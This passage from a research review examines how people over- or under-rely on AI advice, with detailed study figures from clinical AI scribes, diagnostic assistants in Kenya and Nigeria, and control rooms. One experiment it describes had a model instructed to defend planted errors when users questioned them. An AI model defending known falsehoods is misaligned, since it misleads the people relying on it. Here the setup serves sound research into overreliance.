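Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* means they lean towards their own answers.

The doctor's hit rate is 0.75 and false alarm rate 0.56, which gives a *d′* of 0.53 and a *c* of −0.41. The colleague's rates are 0.88 and 0.89, which gives a *d′* of −0.07 and a *c* of −1.19. The doctor has some ability to spot wrong advice, and the colleague has none. These estimates are fragile because they depend on only nine pieces of wrong advice. If the colleague had rejected one more piece of wrong advice, their *d′* would have been 0.39.

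Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. So people were roughly as poor as the invented doctor at telling good advice from bad, but unlike the doctor, they tended to favour their own answers.

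Under-reliance was the more common failure in these data, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which people readily accepted wrong answers. The study design may partly explain this. People may be reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to, but those who ask a chatbot an open question often have no earlier answer to drop.

### Separating two kinds of loss

A person can lose accuracy by following an AI too often or too rarely, and also by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure these two losses separately in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, sees both the person's answer and the AI's, and chooses between them as well as possible.

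In the example, an ideal decision-maker who could always tell which answer was right would follow the assistant in 24 of the 33 disagreements and be right in 94 cases out of 100. The next step is to ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the assistant exactly as often as the real person did:

| | Doctor | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the person follows the assistant | 23 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
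| Best possible result at that reliance level | 93 | 89 |
| Actual result | 83 | 83 |
| Reliance loss (94 minus the best possible result) | 1 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss (best possible minus actual result) | 10 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sets of answers. Here that gain is 94 − 85 = 9 cases, so the doctor's losses become 0.11 and 1.11.

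Almost all of the doctor's loss comes from following the assistant in the wrong cases, so advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would hardly help. The colleague would gain from accepting the assistant's answers less often. Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" for a reliance level above the ideal. By that definition, the doctor slightly under-relies, even though the doctor gave up five right answers for wrong ones.

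The figure of 94 is generous because it depends on each case containing enough information to show who is right. Cases in real data often don't, so Guo and colleagues instead estimate upper and lower limits for the ideal.

One study reanalysed three published experiments. In one of them, people answered questions from a law school entrance test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than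 the AI alone.

The framework also lets researchers score some mistakes as worse than others. If each of the doctor's five bad switches led to an overdose and each of the 18 good ones only avoided a delay, the assistant would do net harm if an overdose counted as more than 3.6 times as bad as a delay.

### What breaks down in open conversation

These measures assume one question, one piece of advice and one decision. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people in a chat rephrase their questions, refine the answers and combine parts of several replies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measures stop working under these conditions.

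Often people have no first answer to record, as when a doctor asks for a maximum dose because they don't know it. Researchers can make people commit to an answer before asking, but that may make them think harder than they would at work. An experiment on predicting whether offenders would be re-arrested found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the advice from the start, though Guo and colleagues question that comparison.

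Advice can also build up over several turns. Suppose an assistant mentions a diagnosis early on, the doctor asks which tests would confirm it, and by the sixth turn both are discussing treatment. Researchers can't mark a single moment when the doctor accepted the diagnosis. The doctor's questions can also change the assistant's accuracy. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on three sets of clinical questions. When the models received the possible answers in stages instead of all at once, their accuracy and ability to resist wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average. An assistant that scores 85% on single questions may therefore do worse in a consultation.

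A reply can also be partly right, for example by naming the correct drug but the wrong interval between doses. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest scoring the parts of a reply separately, or measuring how much of its wording or meaning remains in the person's final text. But similar wording is weak evidence of over-reliance, since a doctor should keep the correct parts.

Good assistants make too few errors for a short study to measure how people respond to wrong answers. Relative self-reliance counts only cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. If an assistant makes 5 errors per 1,000 answers and the person's first answer is right in 70% of those cases, a researcher needs about 286 answers to get one usable case. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the examples so that half of the 16 answers each participant saw were wrong, although their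 AI was 86% accurate.

### Replacing the missing first answer

A comparison group can replace the first answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but it displayed them to the doctors on the screen in only some of the consultations.

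When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%. Without the cases where the suggestion was hidden, a researcher might have blamed the assistant for all of the 55.8%. Only the 17-percentage-point difference can be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and it was not statistically significant.

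The doctors and the assistant probably shared so many mistakes partly because the assistant had only the information the doctors asked for. If a doctor doesn't ask about a recent flight, both miss a risk factor for a blood clot. The method can measure reliance across a group but can't identify which doctors were misled. Some authors worked for the assistant's manufacturer.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, researchers put known mistakes into the assistant's replies and count how many remain in people's work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes such a test, in which 77 people used a model in open chat. The researchers planted 11 errors in a summary of a scientific article and 20 in suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. They told the model to defend the errors if anyone questioned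 them. Each person's score was the number of errors left in their final text divided by the number planted.

This score can be calculated without a first answer, and people can talk with the assistant for as many turns as they like. But it doesn't always reflect whether people checked for errors, because someone who writes a very short summary will keep fewer errors than someone who writes a long one, even if neither checks anything. The researchers also told participants to use the assistant and warned them that they might be paid less if they did not take the task seriously, so the scores may overstate how much people would rely on it by choice.

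Letting people choose whether to consult an assistant makes a study more realistic but its results harder to interpret. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. For one group, ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the 44 doctors consulted it, and the group given the errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. The comparison includes doctors who never saw an error, so it understates the effect on those who did. For example, if the groups had differed by 7 points overall, the difference among doctors who consulted ChatGPT would have been about 10.

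The rate of planted errors matters too. A follow-up trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, put errors in three of the six cases. A mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* was somewhat closer to ordinary use. Its 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Still, a 30% error rate is far higher than hospitals would accept from a real product, and people who notice so many errors may become more careful than they would be at work.

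A more realistic test would give each person many correct answers followed by one wrong one. With 100 participants, this produces only 100 useful observations. If 60 participants accepted the wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate would be about 50% to 70%. In real work, someone would also have to intercept the planted error before it affected a patient or a power line, so most tests of this kind belong in a simulator.

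### Logs, gaze and working without the agent

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but many did not measure whether people doubted or checked the answers. Records of how often people check answers can reveal a risk before any harm occurs. A grid operator who accepts 50 right answers without opening a manual has a perfect score for accuracy, but would probably have accepted a wrong answer too.

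In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people could answer questions by watching a video, asking an AI, or both. The AI was helpful in one round and deceptive in the next. For short videos, the share of people who asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. Some people evidently became suspicious, but most did not check in this way. Researchers also can't tell from the log whether those who opened the video understood what they saw.

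The Copenhagen test looked for signs of over-reliance in clicks, scrolling and typing. People who kept many errors in their trip plans typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They were also more likely to read the task carefully before using the assistant. These patterns could eventually be used to warn people while they work, but some were found in small groups, one of them just seven people. Detecting the patterns also requires a mouse and keyboard, so this would not work for a driver or a doctor in sterile gloves.

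For spoken advice, researchers can track whether people look at the source data between hearing the advice and acting on it. An operator might look at the line's actual load, a doctor at the label on the vial, and a driver at the oncoming lane. People who don't look almost certainly haven't checked the advice, though looking doesn't prove that they have.

Researchers can also take the assistant away and test how well people work alone. This test measures dependence, which Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from over-reliance. A doctor who has accepted only correct answers for two years has never over-relied on the assistant, but may have forgotten how to work out a dose. To separate loss of skill from tiredness or harder questions, researchers also need to test people before they start using the assistant and compare them with a group that never uses it.

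In a real clinic, researchers may have only written records to compare. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer program could tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from the notes of those who had not. The program did little better than chance, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is evidence against widespread copying, but the test would probably miss an occasional wrong diagnosis that a doctor took from the chatbot and rewrote in their own words.

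### Recording load and reliance together

Only five of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people how mentally demanding the task was. Without a measure of load, researchers can't tell whether people accepted an error because they were overloaded or because they saw no need to check.

To test whether cognitive load affects reliance, researchers need to vary the load themselves, for example by adding alarms or traffic, and to decide at random who receives wrong advice and when. A correlation between load and reliance is not enough, because a busy operator may skip checks due to the load, but skipping checks also lowers the load. Across a group, the two effects could cancel out.

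In a control room simulator, such an experiment could work like this:

1. Each operator handles 40 alarms, half in quiet periods and half in busy ones, while an assistant gives spoken advice.
2. The assistant is wrong four times, twice in each kind of period. A comparison group handles the same alarms without hearing the advice, which shows how often operators would make the same mistakes anyway.
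3. Operators do the Detection Response Task (DRT) throughout, and the researchers analyse responses separately for the time when the assistant is speaking, the time when the operator is deciding, and the seconds afterwards.
4. An eye tracker records whether operators look at the relevant display before they act, and they fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each period.
5. Some operators do everything except the DRT, in case pressing the button itself leaves them less attention for checking.

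With 40 operators hearing the advice, this design would include 80 wrong answers from the assistant in quiet periods and 80 in busy ones. If operators accepted 40% of the wrong answers in quiet periods and 60% in busy ones, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 5 to 35 percentage points. A study of this size could detect a large effect of load but not a small one.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both over-reliance and load while people used AI for writing and other office work. It compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan. Ratings on five of the six NASA-TLX scales differed between tasks but not significantly between these methods. As in White and colleagues' experiment with programmers, the questionnaire may have missed differences that a DRT would have detected.

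*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) varied cognitive load by giving people either a simple or a complex dialogue with a chatbot before they made a decision. The researchers confirmed with the NASA-TLX that the complex dialogue was more demanding. They measured biases in people's decisions, but not whether people accepted wrong advice. Adding planted errors to the same design would test directly whether a demanding conversation makes people more likely to accept what the chatbot tells them.

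## Conversational AI in clinical work

Clinicians use conversational AI in three main ways, and the balance between distraction and wrong answers differs in each:

- Recording tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They don't speak, so they have little chance to distract anyone, but a doctor may sign a draft that contains a mistake.
- Advice tools suggest a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. The doctor is usually at a desk and can stop to read, so the main danger is accepting wrong advice.
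- Voice agents answer questions during a procedure or an emergency. The doctor or nurse has to listen and judge the answer while also watching the patient, so both dangers occur at once.

Using voice agents during procedures is the riskiest use and has the least evidence. Researchers have run randomised trials of recording tools and advice tools, but have barely begun to measure how voice agents affect attention.

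### Recording tools and workload

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to use one of two recording tools, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or neither, for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of another tool, Abridge, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. All of them eventually received the tool, but they started in random order, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

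Two other studies were not randomized. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 took up a recording tool. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports surveys of 263 clinicians before they had a tool and again after 30 days with it.

| Source | Time spent on notes | Workload or exhaustion |
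|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 9.5% less with Nabla; 1.7% less with DAX Copilot, not significant | Task load, out of 400: 31.7 points lower with Nabla, 39.9 lower with DAX Copilot |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Share with high work exhaustion: 56.1% before, 35.4% after |
| *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | No figure given |
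| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Less time after hours | Share with burnout: 51.9% before, 38.8% after |

The time savings are modest, partly because many doctors used the tools only some of the time. In the trial of two tools, doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, notes for them took about a third less time. The time saved also depends on the tool. When doctors tried two tools in turn in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), both reduced burnout but one saved more time.

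The workload results are encouraging but less secure. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, describes the fall in task load as significant for both tools in the two-tool trial, but the 95% interval for Nabla runs from a fall of 63.8 points to a rise of 0.4. Doctors also knew whether they had a tool, and those who had hoped for one may have reported a lower workload because they got it.

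Doctors may give a lower workload rating because they are relieved to have fewer notes to write in the evening, not because they had more attention to spare during the consultation. The Detection Response Task (DRT) could distinguish between these explanations in simulated visits, since a doctor who is no longer typing should respond faster to the vibrations.

### Do doctors check the drafts?

The most detailed evidence comes from a two-month pilot at a Californian health system, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with a recording tool and graded 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They found that:

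- 18% of the drafts left out something the doctor would have included
- 11.5% contained something that nobody had said
- 9.3% misreported something that someone had said
- 5.3% had at least one error rated 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm

One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another gave a patient diabetes.

The doctors found these errors when the researchers asked them to look. The only evidence of how they checked notes in everyday work is a record of how much they edited. Across 960 notes, the median share of words changed was 9%, and doctors left 14.9% of notes untouched. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%.

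Doctors may have checked a note and left it unedited because it needed no changes. They had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they graded, so they could have left far more than 14.9% unedited without missing anything. If they left notes unedited regardless of their content, about 8 notes in 1,000 (0.053 × 0.149) would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. Careful reading would lower that figure. But doctors could also rewrite a clumsy sentence and overlook a wrong dose in the next one, so counting only unedited notes could miss many of the errors that entered the record.

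The grading probably missed some errors, because the doctors could check the draft only against their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later. Omissions are especially easy to overlook, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

Some mistakes are too strange to cause much harm. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft in which pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became "plantenzorg", or plant care. The same clinic found a more worrying mistake in a heart patient's note, which advised the patient to continue chemotherapy. The advice sounded plausible because the patient had talked about having cancer, but giving it was not the cardiologist's role.

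In the two-tool trial, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Afshar and Baumann report an average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5 for 7,966 notes, but a language model did the scoring and may have missed the same kinds of error as the model that wrote the notes. A test with deliberately planted errors would give clearer evidence of accuracy.

### Where the saved effort goes

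AI scribes could improve care if doctors spent the time saved on patients. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-writing took up 36.3% of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The visits did not become significantly shorter. If their length had stayed the same, about a quarter of each visit would have been free for other things.

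Clinicians say much of this time goes to the patient. They reported more focused attention in the 263-person survey, and Afshar and Baumann's ten interviewees described less mental strain and a greater focus on the patient. Twenty patients in Wisconsin also said their clinicians were more present and more likely to ask open questions. But the researchers had invited 856 patients, and those who volunteered may have been unusually happy with their care.

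*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* reports that people feel more connected during the visit, but scores on formal patient-experience surveys don't necessarily rise. Patients may not notice the difference, or may already have given high scores before clinicians started using the tool.

Neither kind of survey measures attention directly. Researchers could film where doctors look, or have an actor playing the patient mention a worrying symptom in passing and see how many doctors follow it up.

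### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of doctors who could consult ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations were all correct scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

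The 73.3% score is an average over three cases with correct advice and three with wrong advice. If these doctors matched the other group when the advice was correct, they scored about 62% when it was wrong (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7). So the course did not fully protect them from wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether these doctors would have scored higher than 62% on their own.

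Cusacovich and colleagues provide that missing comparison. In their 260 simulated consultations, the assistant always produced a diagnosis, but the doctor could see it in only 140 of them. The published counts make it possible to work out how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct, assuming that it matched the assistant's whenever both were right:

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor could see it | Doctor couldn't see it |
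|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Doctors' accuracy rose by about 18 points when they saw a right suggestion and fell by about the same amount when they saw a wrong one. At these rates, the assistant would not improve accuracy overall if it were right only half the time. It was right in 64% of the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions. However, the groups are small, and the raw counts aren't adjusted for differences between doctors or cases.

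Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the study's main measure was whether at least one was correct. After adjustment, this was the case in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the adjusted figures were 57.0% and 47.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, raising accuracy by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter. This pattern is plausible, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers ranked cases by how well doctors did without help, using only about three unaided attempts per case. Some cases will have looked hard because those few doctors were unlucky, and other doctors would have done better on them even without the assistant.

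Consultations with the assistant lasted 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. Doctors had to read changing suggestions while talking to the patient, a secondary task even though the assistant never spoke. The study did not measure whether they missed anything the patient said.

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy. The system gave a category rather than an answer in ordinary language, so fluent wording can't explain the result.

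Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers from GPT-4, and others may have asked it poor questions.

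### Telling good advice from bad in a clinic

Written cases leave out much of what makes clinical work difficult, such as a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's advice in 660 real patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with three years of training examined each patient and wrote a plan. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, so no patient's care depended on the model.

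The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41% in response to the advice, and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Yet the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement when they compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

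The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, they were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of them, so they were not simply deferring to the model. But they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's, and rejecting advice doesn't help much if people can't tell which parts are wrong.

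Agreement with a doctor is an imperfect standard, because the doctor can be wrong or may have heard something from the patient that the health worker didn't. But any such gap in information affected the plans both before and after the advice, so it can't easily explain why the advice made so little difference.

Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. Language models are good at making a plan look complete and consistent, and a reader who never met the patient has little else to judge. Trials that measure quality from notes alone may therefore overstate how much AI advice improves care.

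### Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used language-model advice on a much larger scale. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who complete three years of study and a one-year internship. They don't talk with Penda's tool, AI Consult, which checks their typed notes in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how its alerts reach them:

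1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another part.
2. GPT-4o checks everything written so far and returns a result, in under three seconds on average.
3. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means moderate concern, and the clinician can open it or ignore it. A red alert opens on top of the record, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.
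4. The clinician can change the decision or leave it. Changing it starts another check.

Small details of this design affected the clinicians' attention. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited after each entry in case an alert was coming. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of an unfinished entry, and so another alert. Timing also mattered, because if the check ran only when the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to take it back.

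Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

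Showing clinicians the alerts was evidently not enough to make them act. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, roughly the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda sped up the tool, coached staff and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues.

Green ticks carried a different risk, because a clinician could assume they always meant "correct". Reviewers found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment, and diagnostic errors in 20.5% of those with a green result for diagnosis. These rates were much lower than after a red result, so the colours were informative. However, the reviewers agreed only moderately often about what counted as an error.

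In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult's effect on patients in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

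After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and would have needed far more patients to detect a modest effect.

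The notes again looked better with the tool, and reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The Nigerian results make both findings weaker evidence of better care.

Under-reliance was the more visible problem in this trial. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. At least 484 of these 716 decisions involved following some or all of the advice, because clinicians ignored it completely in only 232 cases.

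If the tool prevents a few serious mistakes among thousands of coughs and fevers, a two-week measure of treatment failure averaged across patients could easily miss the benefit. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition the tool helped to catch. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

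### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on good advice may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without the software was 22.4%.

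Medical Economics describes skill loss among these doctors as already documented, which overstates the evidence. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software. Doctors may have been busier in the second period, or may have examined different kinds of patients without the software. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but couldn't rule out every other change. A stronger study would randomly assign the software to some doctors and then test all of them without it.

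The result also comes from software that marks spots on the screen while the doctor is looking at it, not from a conversational tool. A doctor might learn to wait for the marks and search less actively. A doctor who consults a chatbot has to describe the patient first, and so still practices some of the reasoning. But a chatbot can take over the whole diagnosis rather than one visual search, so the loss of skill could be broader. Agweyu and colleagues cite the colonoscopy study when they warn that sustained reliance could erode skills.

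Penda's data may show the opposite effect. The share of visits in which a clinician's first entry produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may instead have learned what to write to keep the alerts from appearing. Switching the alerts off for a few weeks and having doctors examine the same patients as the clinicians would help distinguish between these explanations.

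### Talk and interruptions during procedures

There is little evidence on voice agents in procedures, so studies of human interruptions are the best guide. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, observed 98 nurses in two Australian hospitals giving 4,271 doses of medicine. Interruptions occurred during 53% of the doses. Each interruption was associated with about 13% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four.

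The nurses' experience did not protect them from clinical errors. But the study was observational, so it can't rule out that complicated patients caused both more interruptions and more errors.

In *Realistic Distractions and Interruptions That Impair Simulated Surgical Performance by Novice Surgeons* (Feuerbacher, Funk and colleagues, 2012), 18 surgical trainees removed a simulated gallbladder with and without distractions. Eight made a major error when distracted, compared with one without distractions. Questions that interrupted the trainee led to the most errors, followed by side conversations. Ten trainees also forgot something they had been told to do later when distracted, compared with four without distractions.

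The participants were trainees on a simulator, and an experienced surgeon might cope better. Still, an agent that asks "Did you mean the left kidney?" is interrupting with a question, the kind of interruption that did the most harm in this study. An agent that waits for the surgeon to speak is less likely to interrupt at a bad moment, but it can still do so if it needs to clarify an ambiguous request.

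Turning to another monitor or asking a nurse may distract a surgeon just as much as using a voice agent. A fair test would have surgeons get the same information from an agent, a colleague and a screen during a simulated operation, with a small change in the patient's heart rhythm as each answer arrives. It would measure whether surgeons notice the change, which cannot be inferred from how accurately the agent carries out commands.

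### What carries over from driving

Doctors using conversational AI would probably miss signals as drivers do. Nothing about the DRT is specific to cars, and a doctor composing a question has less attention for a monitor, just as a driver has less for a vibration. If the cognitive control hypothesis is right, a surgeon's practised stitching might continue as smoothly as lane keeping on a calm road, while an unusual drop in blood pressure might go unnoticed for longer. Nobody has tested that prediction with a conversational agent. Operating theatres also have audible alarms and other people watching the patient, so one person's lapse is more likely to be corrected than a lone driver's.

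Interruptions can also affect clinical work after they end, but in a different way from driving. The Utah researchers looked for slow reactions because driving continues whether or not the driver remembers what they were doing. Clinical tasks have steps that people can forget. In *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* (2010), Westbrook, Coiera and colleagues found that emergency doctors did not return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks while the researchers were watching. A doctor might recover their reaction speed within half a minute of talking to an agent and still have left out a step. The 27-second figure from driving is therefore weak evidence of how long a nurse needs to recover after an agent speaks.

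The crash data for hands-free calls do not apply to clinical work. Those drivers could save a conversation for an easy stretch of road, whereas an anaesthetist who needs to check a dose has to ask when the patient needs the drug. The limits on glances away from the road have no clinical meaning either, since a doctor may catch a wrong answer by looking at the screen or the vial.

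## Conversational AI in control rooms, aviation and factories

Control room operators may spend hours watching a plant run normally and then face many alarms at once. An assistant that answers questions could save them a lot of searching when that happens. But it would also be talking in a room where people need to hear each other, and a wrong diagnosis could lead the whole crew to work on the wrong fault.

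There is little direct evidence, and it is hard to find a trial that recorded how working operators, pilots or air traffic controllers responded to wrong answers from a language model. The best evidence on failures comes from studies of older kinds of automation, and much of the newer work relies on students, simulators or online volunteers.

### Quiet hours and busy minutes

Automation can reduce routine work but leave operators with little to do until something goes wrong and the mental demands on them suddenly rise, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026).

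Operators also have to find the right display. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with six sections, which operators switch between using on-screen buttons. An agent with access to all six could tell an operator what had changed in the sections they weren't viewing.

Speech is less of an advantage here than in a car. Air traffic controllers talk with pilots, other controllers and vehicles on the airfield. According to *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025), they can't see most of these people, so they have to rely on words and intonation alone. Their main task already uses both hearing and speech, so multiple resource theory predicts that a talking agent would interfere more with a controller's work than with a driver's.

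Workload can also be very uneven across a crew. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an agent for nuclear control rooms that estimates each operator's workload during an emergency. The agent gave one operator an overall score of about 56 and the other two 33 and 37. The crew's average was 42, even though the first operator's estimated mental demand had reached the maximum of 100. These figures are the software's own estimates, so they are weak evidence of the operators' actual workload. But an agent that speaks to the whole room when the average looks moderate could still interrupt an operator with no attention to spare.

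### The ironies of automation

The classic account of these problems is by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at those remaining tasks in several ways:

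- Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been watching may overshoot and correct repeatedly.
- People remember how a plant works by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching doesn't replace this.
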